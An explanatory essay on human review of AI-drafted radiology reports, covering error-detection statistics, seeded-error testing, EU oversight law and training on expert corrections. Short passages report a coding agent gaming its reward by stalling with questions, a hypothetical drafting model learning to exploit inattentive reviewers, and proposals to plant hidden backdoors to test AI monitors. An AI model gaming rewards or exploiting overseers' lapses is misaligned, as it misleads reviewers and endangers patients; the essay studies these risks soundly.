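With the new model, review raises the number of errors from 100 to 149. The hospital could easily miss this, because its signed reports are still better than they were under the old model. The radiologists' lapse in attention is only part of the cause. If they had kept catching 70% of errors, review would still have left 129 findings wrong, because right drafts now outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, which gives radiologists far more chances to introduce an error than to correct one.

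But the false-correction rate might not stay at 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do, but also raise fewer false alarms. If the radiologists' false-correction rate fell to 0.4%, about 90 findings would be wrong after review, so review would help slightly. A hospital therefore has to measure both rates again whenever it changes the model.

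Detection can also fall even when reviewers are not careless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks a draft only as long as checking saves time overall. In the paper's example, finding an existing error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes, and checking finds existing errors at a rate of one fifth per minute. If $e$ is the draft error rate, the first minute of checking saves more time than it takes only if $e \times 590/5$ is more than 1, which requires $e$ to be above about 0.85%.

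Above that rate, the worker keeps checking until only 0.85% of drafts contain an undetected error, however good the model is. The worker therefore catches 83% of errors if the model is wrong 5% of the time, and 15% if it is wrong 1% of the time. Lijo concludes that in this range a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the share of drafts with undetected errors. The calculation assumes that repairs never introduce errors, so any false corrections would strengthen the case against checking.

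A reviewer who overestimates the model will check too little. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs, so the result may not hold for people. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

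### When some errors matter more

Counting errors treats a clumsy measurement and a missed collapsed lung as equally bad. Let $a$ be the average harm from an error that review removes, and $b$ the average harm from one that it adds. Review reduces the total harm if

$$e\,d\,a > (1-e)\,f\,b$$

With the new model, the radiologists remove 50 errors and add 99. If the 50 are missed effusions with a harm of 10 each, and the 99 are slightly wrong sizes with a harm of 1 each, review prevents 500 units of harm and causes 99. Review is then well worth doing, even though it increases the number of errors. With the old model, review can do more harm than good even though it reduces the number of errors. If the 350 errors removed are trivial, with a harm of 1 each, and the 95 added are deletions of real findings with a harm of 5 each, review prevents 350 units of harm and causes 475.

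Errors can differ widely in severity. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates in radiology reports of up to 15% to 20%, but only 3% to 5% of those errors pose a tangible risk of a delayed diagnosis or harm from treatment. A hospital can record severity with a simple scale. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of software that drafts notes by listening to consultations, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. Such ratings cover only the errors that physicians notice, so a hospital would also need to rate those they miss or introduce.

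### Seeded errors

A hospital can use seeded errors to estimate the detection rate. It would take drafts that several radiologists have independently confirmed, change "moderate" to "small" in some of them, and mix them into the day's work. The share of altered drafts that a reviewer corrects estimates $d$. If the hospital also mixes in unaltered confirmed drafts, the share in which the reviewer introduces an error estimates $f$. The software must stop every altered report before it reaches a referring doctor.

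Suppose a radiologist puts right 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70%. Wilson's formula gives an interval for her true detection rate, where $\hat d$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of seeded errors and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\hat d + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat d(1-\hat d)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The result is about 56% to 81%. If she had put right 140 of 200, also 70%, the interval would be 63% to 76%.

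Estimating the false-correction rate takes much larger samples because the rate is small. If she spoils 2 of 200 correct drafts, the estimate is 1%, but the interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. With a detection rate of 70%, the break-even draft error rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to nearly 5%, so the hospital couldn't tell whether reviewing a model with a 2% error rate helps or harms. If she spoiled 20 of 2,000, the interval for $f$ would narrow to 0.6%–1.5%.

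*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the basic principles of seeding errors to before airport security screening, quoting a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspection. Airports now use the method routinely under the name threat image projection. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of real bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected item, the software immediately shows whether it was one of the added images. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

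Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and this took an average of 214 tests.

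If the hospital seeded errors at the airport's rate of about 3%, a radiologist who reviews forty drafts a day would take about four months to see 100 seeded errors. The hospital will therefore learn about its radiologists as a group much sooner than about any one of them.

The number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, as average scores rose and the screeners became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

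The researchers also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on the projected images also did better on these tests. But screeners overall found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones, some of which probably look artificial. Seeded errors can therefore be good for comparing reviewers but still overestimate $d$. The study couldn't measure false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, which included many rejected for other reasons, such as oversized liquids.

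Seeded errors can also show when reviewers' attention drops. A newsletter from the aviation security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of projected images in which screeners' detection fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload, then declined faster as the shift went on.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7%, and attending radiologists and residents together caught 80.0%. But a reader can spot a spelling mistake without seeing the image, so these rates may not apply to errors that can only be caught by checking it, such as a wrong effusion size.

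The choice of which errors to plant can determine the result. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A test without such omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak did not measure false positives or establish whether the planted errors resembled those in real papers, so we can't tell from the scores whether using these systems would improve a paper.

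Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues propose similar tests in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) for companies whose AI agents do research. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden way into the system, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Some companies have let outsiders test their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. They also warn that reviewers who suspect a test may behave differently, which would probably make detection look better than it is. Seeding also makes errors more common. If 1% of drafts are wrong and the hospital seeds errors in another 3%, radiologists will meet errors about four times as often and may catch a larger share of them than they otherwise would.

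### Second experts and later outcomes

A second expert can look for the model's own errors, which avoids the problem of artificial ones. She reads the film without seeing the draft or the signed report, and an adjudicator settles any disagreement.

False corrections are easier for a second expert to find than missed errors, because a reviewer can make a correct draft wrong only by changing it. With the old model, the second expert could find all 95 false corrections by reading the 445 films whose findings the radiologists had changed. The 150 missed errors are scattered among 9,555 unchanged findings, so a random sample of 1,000 of these would contain only about 16.

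Second experts also miss errors. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites evidence that even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences. These misses inflate the estimated detection rate most when both experts miss the same errors. Suppose 50 drafts are wrong, and the first radiologist corrects 35 and misses 15. If the second finds only 5 of those 15, because the rest are faint on the film, the hospital will count only 40 wrong drafts. It will calculate the first radiologist's detection rate as 35 out of 40, or 88%, when the true rate is 35 out of 50, or 70%.

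Later events can reveal errors that both experts missed. A CT scan the next day may show the collapsed lobe, or a doctor may drain the effusion and measure it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that AI companies similarly track defects in AI-generated work, recording how severe each one was and whether it was found during review, after review or once the work was in use.

Outcomes arrive late, though, and not for every patient. A doctor is more likely to order another scan when the report mentions something worrying. Suppose half of the patients for whom the radiologists caught an error have a later scan, but only a tenth of those for whom they missed one. With the old model, the scans would confirm 175 caught errors and reveal 15 missed ones, so the detection rate would appear to be 92%. The hospital can avoid this bias by following up a random sample of patients, if their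 doctors would order a suitable test anyway.

### Why the edit rate proves nothing by itself

The edit rate is the share of drafts that reviewers change. It is the easiest figure to take from the log, but it combines successful corrections, false corrections and style changes, and it leaves out missed errors. In each of these four invented cases, radiologists edit 500 of 10,000 findings.

| Case | Wrong drafts | Put right | Made wrong | Only reworded | Wrong after review |
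|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A worse model | 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 0 | 600 |
| A good model, overconfident reviewers | 100 | 50 | 450 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewers who fix only style | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

A hospital that knew only that its edit rate was 5% couldn't tell these cases apart. A falling edit rate is also ambiguous, since the drafts may have improved or the radiologists may have stopped reading them.

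Much of clinicians' editing of drafts is rewording. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they corrected apparent factual errors, such as wrong names and doses, but also turned paragraphs into lists, moved text between sections and cut repetition. Even with the menu of reasons suggested earlier, the log wouldn't include errors that nobody edited.

Comparing errors before and after review is more informative. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, reviewers must have corrected at least 88% of the notes with errors. Review was clearly worthwhile there, but much of the benefit came from the very high error rate. If a model were wrong 1% of the time, and reviewers corrected 88% of its errors but wrongly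 changed 1% of its correct findings, reviewing 10,000 findings would increase the number of errors from 100 to about 111.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the oversight rule mentioned earlier, applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

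- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

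The Article sets no minimum detection rate and does not mention the risk that an overseer will override correct output. The experiments in which clinicians followed advice from a system they knew to be unreliable also suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. But an overseer needs some idea of how often a system is wrong to understand its limitations, so estimates of $e$, $d$ and $f$ would be useful evidence that the oversight works.

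For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. The second check catches far fewer mistakes if the same resemblance misleads both people.

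These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, the legal news site National Law Review reports. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Freshfields notes that the original date was impractical partly because the technical standards providers need to show compliance would not be ready. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The August 2028 date would apply to the hospital's drafting model if it counts as a high-risk medical device.

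## Training a model on expert corrections

A hospital that has kept its drafts and signed reports can train its drafting model on them, so that radiologists have fewer errors to fix. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed this kind of training for text in general. They point out that a single edit gives developers a target, a preference pair and a cost, which they usually collect separately.

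Suppose a model $\pi$ drafts a forty-word report $y$ from a chest film $x$, and the draft includes "small left pleural effusion, stable since the previous film". The radiologist changes "small" to "moderate" and "stable" to "increased", then signs the corrected report $y'$. Given the film, the model assigns a probability to every possible text, and $\pi(y' \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to the corrected report.

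### Three signals from one edit

SFT uses the correction as a target. Over $n$ reports, it looks for the model that gives the corrections the highest average log probability:

$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{SFT}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

Raising the probability of "moderate" from 0.1 to 0.6, for example, cuts that word's loss from 2.30 to 0.51.

The 38 words that the radiologist didn't change are targets too. If the model gave each of the two changed words a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.9, the changed words add 4.6 to the loss and the other 38 add 4.0. Nearly half of the loss comes from words she didn't change, whether or not she checked them.

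Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the draft as well. Like coactive learning, it assumes only that the correction is better than the draft. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this training. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the loss used to train InstructGPT's reward model, but each text's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. The hospital therefore doesn't need a separate reward model. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$, and training makes the correction three times as probable and the draft a third as probable. The bracket is then $0.5 \times \log 9 = 1.10$, and the loss falls to 0.29. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller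 change in the probabilities would reduce the loss by the same amount, so the model would stay closer to its starting point.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. It would also fall to 0.29 if the correction became half as probable and the draft one-eighteenth as probable. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the radiologist's wording less probable, and the lost probability may go to texts that nobody has reviewed.

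The third signal is the amount of editing. Misra and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the correction, and in their experiments they divide by the length of the draft. Two changed words in forty make a cost $c$ of 0.05. A second model $f$ then learns to predict the cost of a draft by minimising $(f(x,y) - c)^2$, and reinforcement learning trains the drafting model to make the average of

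$$f(x,y) + \beta \log \rho$$

as small as possible. Here $y$ is a fresh draft, and $\rho$ is the number of times more probable that training has made it. The second term penalises drafts that have become much more probable than they were before training. Predictions may be poor for drafts unlike those in the log, so the theoretical version uses the highest cost that is still consistent with the data.

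The number of changed words is a poor measure of harm. Changing "left" to "right" in this report gives a penalty of 0.025, while deleting a harmless ten-word repetition gives a penalty of 0.25. The hospital could give more weight to changes that the radiologist has marked as correcting factual errors.

The signals also differ in what they take from a draft that comes back unchanged.

| Signal | Edited draft | Draft signed unchanged |
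|---|---|---|
| SFT | Makes the correction more probable | Makes the draft more probable |
| DPO | Favours the correction over the draft | Has no effect, because the two texts are the same |
| Edit cost | Penalises the draft by the amount of editing | Gives the draft a cost of zero, the best possible |

A radiologist who signs without reading therefore distorts SFT and the edit cost but not DPO.

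### What more corrections can fix

Misra and colleagues prove how close each method comes to an ideal drafting model, which balances needing little editing against staying close to the original model.

The result of SFT depends on how thoroughly people edit. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest chance, over all drafts, that a reviewer turns a draft into the best possible text. One round of editing then closes at least a share $\gamma$ of the gap between the drafts and the ideal, measured as the difference between their probability distributions over texts. If the gap is 0.4 and $\gamma$ is 0.75, at most 0.1 remains. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, as much as 0.36 may remain. SFT imitates the edited reports, including the faults that partial edits leave in them. Collecting more reports makes the imitation more exact but doesn't close the remaining gap.

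The bound for DPO has no such remainder, because even a half-finished edit shows which text is better. But DPO needs more reports when coverage is poor, meaning that the logged pairs provide little information about the alternatives the model must choose between. If radiologists only correct the sizes of effusions, the log contains almost no evidence about how to describe a fracture.

Both results assume that reviewers favor one wording over another as strongly as the ideal model does. If the ideal model would write "moderate" nine times as often as "small" for a film, the radiologist must be nine times as likely to change "small" to "moderate" as the reverse. A radiologist who calls every effusion moderate breaks this assumption, and DPO would train the model to do the same.

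Learning from the edit cost works best when the original model writes good reports fairly often and the edit cost follows a simple pattern. Misra and colleagues did not test this method because it was hard to implement.

### An experiment without human editors

They did test the other two, on summaries and emails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote the drafts, and another model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them in place of a human user. This simulated user had a hidden list of preferences for each kind of document, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough editor applied the whole list to every draft, while a partial editor applied a random selection from it. Each kind of editor produced 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails for training. The trained models then wrote 200 new texts for a thorough editor, and the table gives the average edit cost. The edit cost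 can exceed 1 when the edited text is longer than the draft.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

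On summaries, SFT on thorough edits cut the cost from 0.95 to 0.54, while SFT on partial edits cut it only from 0.94 to 0.93. This fits the theory, but the 0.93 is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over three runs. When a different language model simulated the user at test time, SFT on the same partial edits cut the cost from 0.86 to 0.77. Partial edits probably help SFT a little, though far less than thorough ones.

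DPO did better than SFT on emails and on partially edited summaries, but on thoroughly edited summaries it did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO, or with the combined loss, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring. Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss gave by far the best summaries, perhaps because SFT directly raises the probability of the edited text, which DPO doesn't necessarily do.

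The method in the last row keeps all three trained models and tracks each one's average edit cost during use. For each new text, it picks the model with the lowest average, with an allowance for models it has tried less often. This method was rarely the best choice, but it had the smallest worst-case shortfall. A hospital could do the same with several retrained drafting models if all of them were safe enough to use.

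These results concern style. The simulated partial editor was also more helpful than a tired radiologist would be, because it left out preferences at random, so every preference appeared somewhere in the training data. A radiologist who overlooks collapsed lobes may overlook them in every report, and then no edit in the log would teach the model to mention them.

### Corrections that contain what the model could not know

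The word "increased" in the example is also a problem if the model received only today's film, because the word compares that film with the previous one. SFT would still make "increased" more probable, and the model would learn to report changes that its input doesn't show.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found in *Actionable Feedback* that edits like this are common. They examined records of 30,000 American consultations for which an AI product had drafted part of the clinical note, and estimated that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. The new information could well have been true, since the clinician may have examined the patient or spoken to a colleague.

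The records were private, so Jeong and colleagues built a public substitute from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small language models summarised each stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. SFT on these edited drafts made the models' summaries more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the notes. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, the Qwen model fell from 3.39 to 1.94, the Llama model from 2.92 to 1.95 and the Gemma model from 2.32 to 2.14.

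To fix this, GPT-5.5 split each edited summary into separate changes before training and reversed those it judged unsupported by the notes. SFT on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy, although they were longer than the original drafts and so had more room for error. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries of ten stays. In 80% of cases, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on unfiltered edits. In 90%, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

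Ten stays is a small sample, and simulated edits may differ from real ones. The filter also made mistakes, and it agreed with clinicians on 78% of the changes checked for the Gemma model. Jeong and colleagues also tried to remove personal style preferences, but GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on these only 52% of the time.

A radiologist knows where her information came from, so the hospital could add "from information the model did not have" to its menu of reasons for an edit. If the missing information is an earlier film, giving the model that film would be better still, because "increased" would then be a fair training target.

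### Marking passages instead of rewriting them

Experts have limited time for edits, and marking a fault takes less effort than repairing it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read long answers to questions about documents, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. The model that had written the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each version of the answer formed a preference pair with the next, and 277 answers gave 1,303 pairs.

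Marking the answers added little work. Annotators took an average of 455 seconds to mark a pair of answers and choose the better one, compared with 419 seconds to choose without marking. They presumably spent most of that time reading.

Four people then compared answers from the trained models. The table gives the models' Elo scores. Elo is a rating system from chess in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

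| Training data | Elo score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Pairs of separate answers, ranked by people | 1465 |
| Each original answer with its first rewrite | 1525 |
| Each original answer with its final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every version with the next | 1634 |

Training on every step beat training on ranked answers by 169 points, which means it won about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for that lead is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because there were so few human comparisons, but the difference was also large when measured by an automatic judge. The scores in the last two rows are too close to tell apart.

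DPO sometimes failed completely on the step-by-step pairs, whose two texts are nearly identical. CH-Wang and colleagues mention the fall in the preferred text's probability, described above, as one known cause of such failures. Most of their models did best with a related loss designed for pairs of similar texts. A radiologist's edits also produce nearly identical texts, differing in two words out of forty, so a hospital that tries DPO should check that the model assigns the corrected texts a higher probability as training proceeds.

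Nobody confirmed that each rewrite was an improvement. That may not matter much for a question about a restaurant review. But if a radiologist marks "small" as wrong, the model might replace it with "large", which could also be wrong, and the hospital would then train the model to prefer one wrong answer over another. To prevent this, the radiologist would have to approve each rewrite, which uses up some of the time that marking saved.

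### Keeping preferences in the prompt

Some corrections reflect one person's taste, and a hospital wouldn't want to retrain a shared model for every radiologist. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a system that learns a user's preferences without changing the model's weights. After a substantial edit, CIPHER uses a language model to describe in words the preference that would explain it, and stores the description with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges their descriptions into one and adds the result to the prompt.

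Gao and colleagues tested this for 200 rounds of summaries and 200 of emails, with GPT-4 as both the writer and the simulated user. Compared with no learning, the best versions reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Pasting earlier drafts and their edited versions into the prompt helped less with summaries and almost not at all with emails. Using a single description for every kind of document made summaries worse than no learning, because a preference that suits a film review may not suit a scientific abstract.

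In the small part of this test that involved people, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries. A majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one written from pasted edits in 73% of the pairs.

A radiologist could read a stored description such as "gives the size of an effusion before its side" and correct it if it was wrong, which she can't do with a model's weights. But a description can only change how the model uses what it can already detect. If the model can't detect the effusion on the film, a note that she prefers accurate sizes won't help, and the hospital would have to train the model on films.

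### Training on what people accept

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion takes even less effort than marking one. Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests the next change as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept it by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) is the company's account of training a model on these decisions. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and for some of them the best response is to suggest nothing.

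In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of acceptance, showing it earns on average

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Changing the two rewards moves the threshold. A hospital could use the same idea to make its model leave the size of an effusion blank when a radiologist would probably change it.

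The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the previous model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$), and the acceptance rate rose because the model showed fewer unwanted ones.

This form of reinforcement learning needs decisions about the current model's suggestions, because each update is calculated as if the model being trained had made those suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses to it and trains again, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours. Few hospitals could or should replace a diagnostic model several times a day.

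An acceptance is also a crude signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the method. Its software records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so someone who takes longer to think about a good suggestion counts as having rejected it.

Cursor later extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and that dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. They also describe how the agent learned to exploit gaps in the reward. At one point it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. The rate of editing dropped sharply until the developers changed the reward.

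A drafting model could exploit reviewers' inattention in the same way. Suppose radiologists accept a plausible but wrong sentence 60% of the time, and a correct but surprising one 50% of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the wrong sentence would get 0.35 on average and the correct one 0.25, so training would favour the error. Programmers have some protection because they often run the code and see it fail, whereas a radiologist may never learn that she missed an effusion.

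### When missed errors become targets

SFT on signed reports has a milder form of this problem. Any error the radiologist misses or introduces becomes a training target. How much this harms the model depends on whether her mistakes are random.

A set of films might look alike to the model and all show a moderate effusion that the current model calls "small". If radiologists correct 70% of these drafts, 70% of the targets will contain "moderate", and SFT will teach the model to give that word a probability of about 0.7. A model that always writes its most probable word will then get all of these films right, compared with the 70% that the radiologists corrected. If they correct only 40%, "small" will remain the most probable word and the retrained model will get them all wrong.

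When a model is trained on corrections, it matters whether reviewers catch more than half of each kind of error. Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers caught most misspelt or invented numbers but under a third of the errors that depended on definitions, so training on their corrections might fix the first kind and reinforce the second.

Models that choose words in proportion to their probabilities tend to reproduce the mixture of right and wrong targets. Suppose that the hospital retrains such a model repeatedly, and that each version is wrong as often as the signed reports it learned from. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-correction rate of 1%, an initial error rate of 5% falls to 2.5%, then 1.7%, then 1.5%, and settles at 1.4%. This is the break-even point from the previous section, where further training on reviewed reports no longer lowers the error rate. If the radiologists then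 become less careful and catch only half of the errors, the error rate rises towards 2%.

False corrections harm preference training more, because DPO learns only from drafts that someone changed. The table uses the 10,000 findings from the previous section and assumes that radiologists made no stylistic changes.

| | Old model (5% wrong) | New model (1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for SFT | 10,000 | 10,000 |
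| Wrong targets | 245 (2.5%) | 149 (1.5%) |
| Preference pairs for DPO | 445 | 149 |
| Pairs that favour the wrong text | 95 (21%) | 99 (66%) |

Two thirds of the pairs from the new model would train it to prefer the error. A second radiologist could prevent this by checking the 149 changed findings before training, which is much less work than checking all 10,000.

### Evidence from models retrained on their own influence

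Research on simpler prediction models supports the worry about systematic mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, describe how a model's errors can corrupt the labels that people record later. Updating the model on those labels then reinforces the errors, until it predicts its own outputs instead of the condition of interest. Various learning techniques did not solve this because the corruption was systematic.

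A model trained partly on its own labels can become more biased even as its overall accuracy rises. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested an image classifier that was already biased towards the label "dog". The classifier's own labels made up either half or 80% of the data added for training, and over 90 rounds the training set grew from 50,000 images to 500,000. The bias grew in both cases, and faster with the larger share of the model's own labels. Overall accuracy also rose, by 2.4% with the smaller share and 1.6% with the larger, since the classifier had more data to learn from. Drafts that a radiologist signs without reading are also labels from the model, so a hospital could see its average accuracy improve while one particular error became more common.

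*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* likewise finds that the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, is misleading when the model influences its later training data. The false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, was a more reliable warning. Updating the model continually was also riskier than refitting it to all the data. This suggests that the hospital should include its original training reports every time it retrains, instead of training each version only on the latest corrections.

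Training on later outcomes instead of the radiologist's wording doesn't fully avoid the problem. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports a simulation by Vaid and colleagues with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, its ability to recognise patients who will survive. When doctors act on a correct warning and save the patient, the patient is recorded as a survivor and the warning looks like a mistake. A drafting model has less influence on how much fluid is in a patient's chest today, so outcomes soon after the film should be safer targets than deaths weeks later.

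A hospital's simplest protection is to exclude from the training data any drafts that radiologists signed without reading, and to include some reports they wrote without a draft. If the hospital reviews only the drafts that look doubtful, it must also account for the resulting skew in the sample.

### Test data that no draft has influenced

Testing the retrained model against more signed reports won't reveal any of these problems. Suppose the old model makes 50 errors in 1,000 findings, and radiologists who see its drafts correct 35 of them. The other 15 remain in the signed reports, so the test will count a retrained model as correct when it repeats those errors and as wrong when it reads the same films correctly.

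Experts show this effect too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts labeling a set of transcripts agreed with a language model 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% of the time when they saw its suggestions. The model's measured accuracy also rose. Some suggestions may have been better than what the experts would have chosen, but scores calculated from assisted labels can't show which.

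Using a different model to draft the test set doesn't solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels had an average F1 of 0.44 when scored against those of unassisted people, but 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's. The two models shared some tendencies that people did not, so a test set drafted by one would inflate the other's score.

The hospital should therefore draw test films at random and have two radiologists read each one without seeing a model's draft, with an adjudicator to settle disagreements. All films from one patient should go either into training or into the test, as in Jeong and colleagues' study. Otherwise, the model might do well because it has seen the same chest before. The test films must also stay out of later rounds of training.

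The hospital should also check the answer key for details that the model's input doesn't support. Jeong and colleagues removed such details from their reference summaries so that a model couldn't score higher by guessing them. But a summary can match the reference and still include claims the input doesn't support, so the hospital should count these separately and reject a model that makes more of them, however closely its reports resemble the radiologists'.

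A test set also has to be large enough. On 1,000 findings, an observed error rate of 5% has a 95% interval from 3.8% to 6.5%. Running both models on the same films makes the comparison more sensitive, since only the findings that exactly one model gets right matter. If the retrained model fixes 20 errors and introduces 10, its error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. With 2,000 findings and the same proportions, they would do so only once or twice in a hundred.

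## Correcting work done in many steps

Suppose the hospital turns its drafting model into an agent that handles a whole case. The agent looks up the patient's earlier films, picks one for comparison, measures the fluid on that film and the new one, writes the findings and proposes a follow-up. In one case, it picks a film from three years ago instead of last week's. Its measurements are accurate, but the report calls a week-old effusion "new" and recommends an urgent CT scan.

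A radiologist can correct the final report as before, but her edits don't show that the agent chose the wrong film. SFT on the corrected report would train the agent to write "unchanged" after looking at a film that shows a clear change.

Recordings of radiologists handling cases from start to finish don't solve this either. Like the good driver's recordings described earlier, they rarely show a recovery, because radiologists nearly always open the right film. After its first mistake, the agent is in a situation that its training data doesn't cover, which makes a second mistake more likely. The agent has caused covariate shift, which means that the inputs a model meets in use differ from those in its training data, even though the right response to each input is the same.

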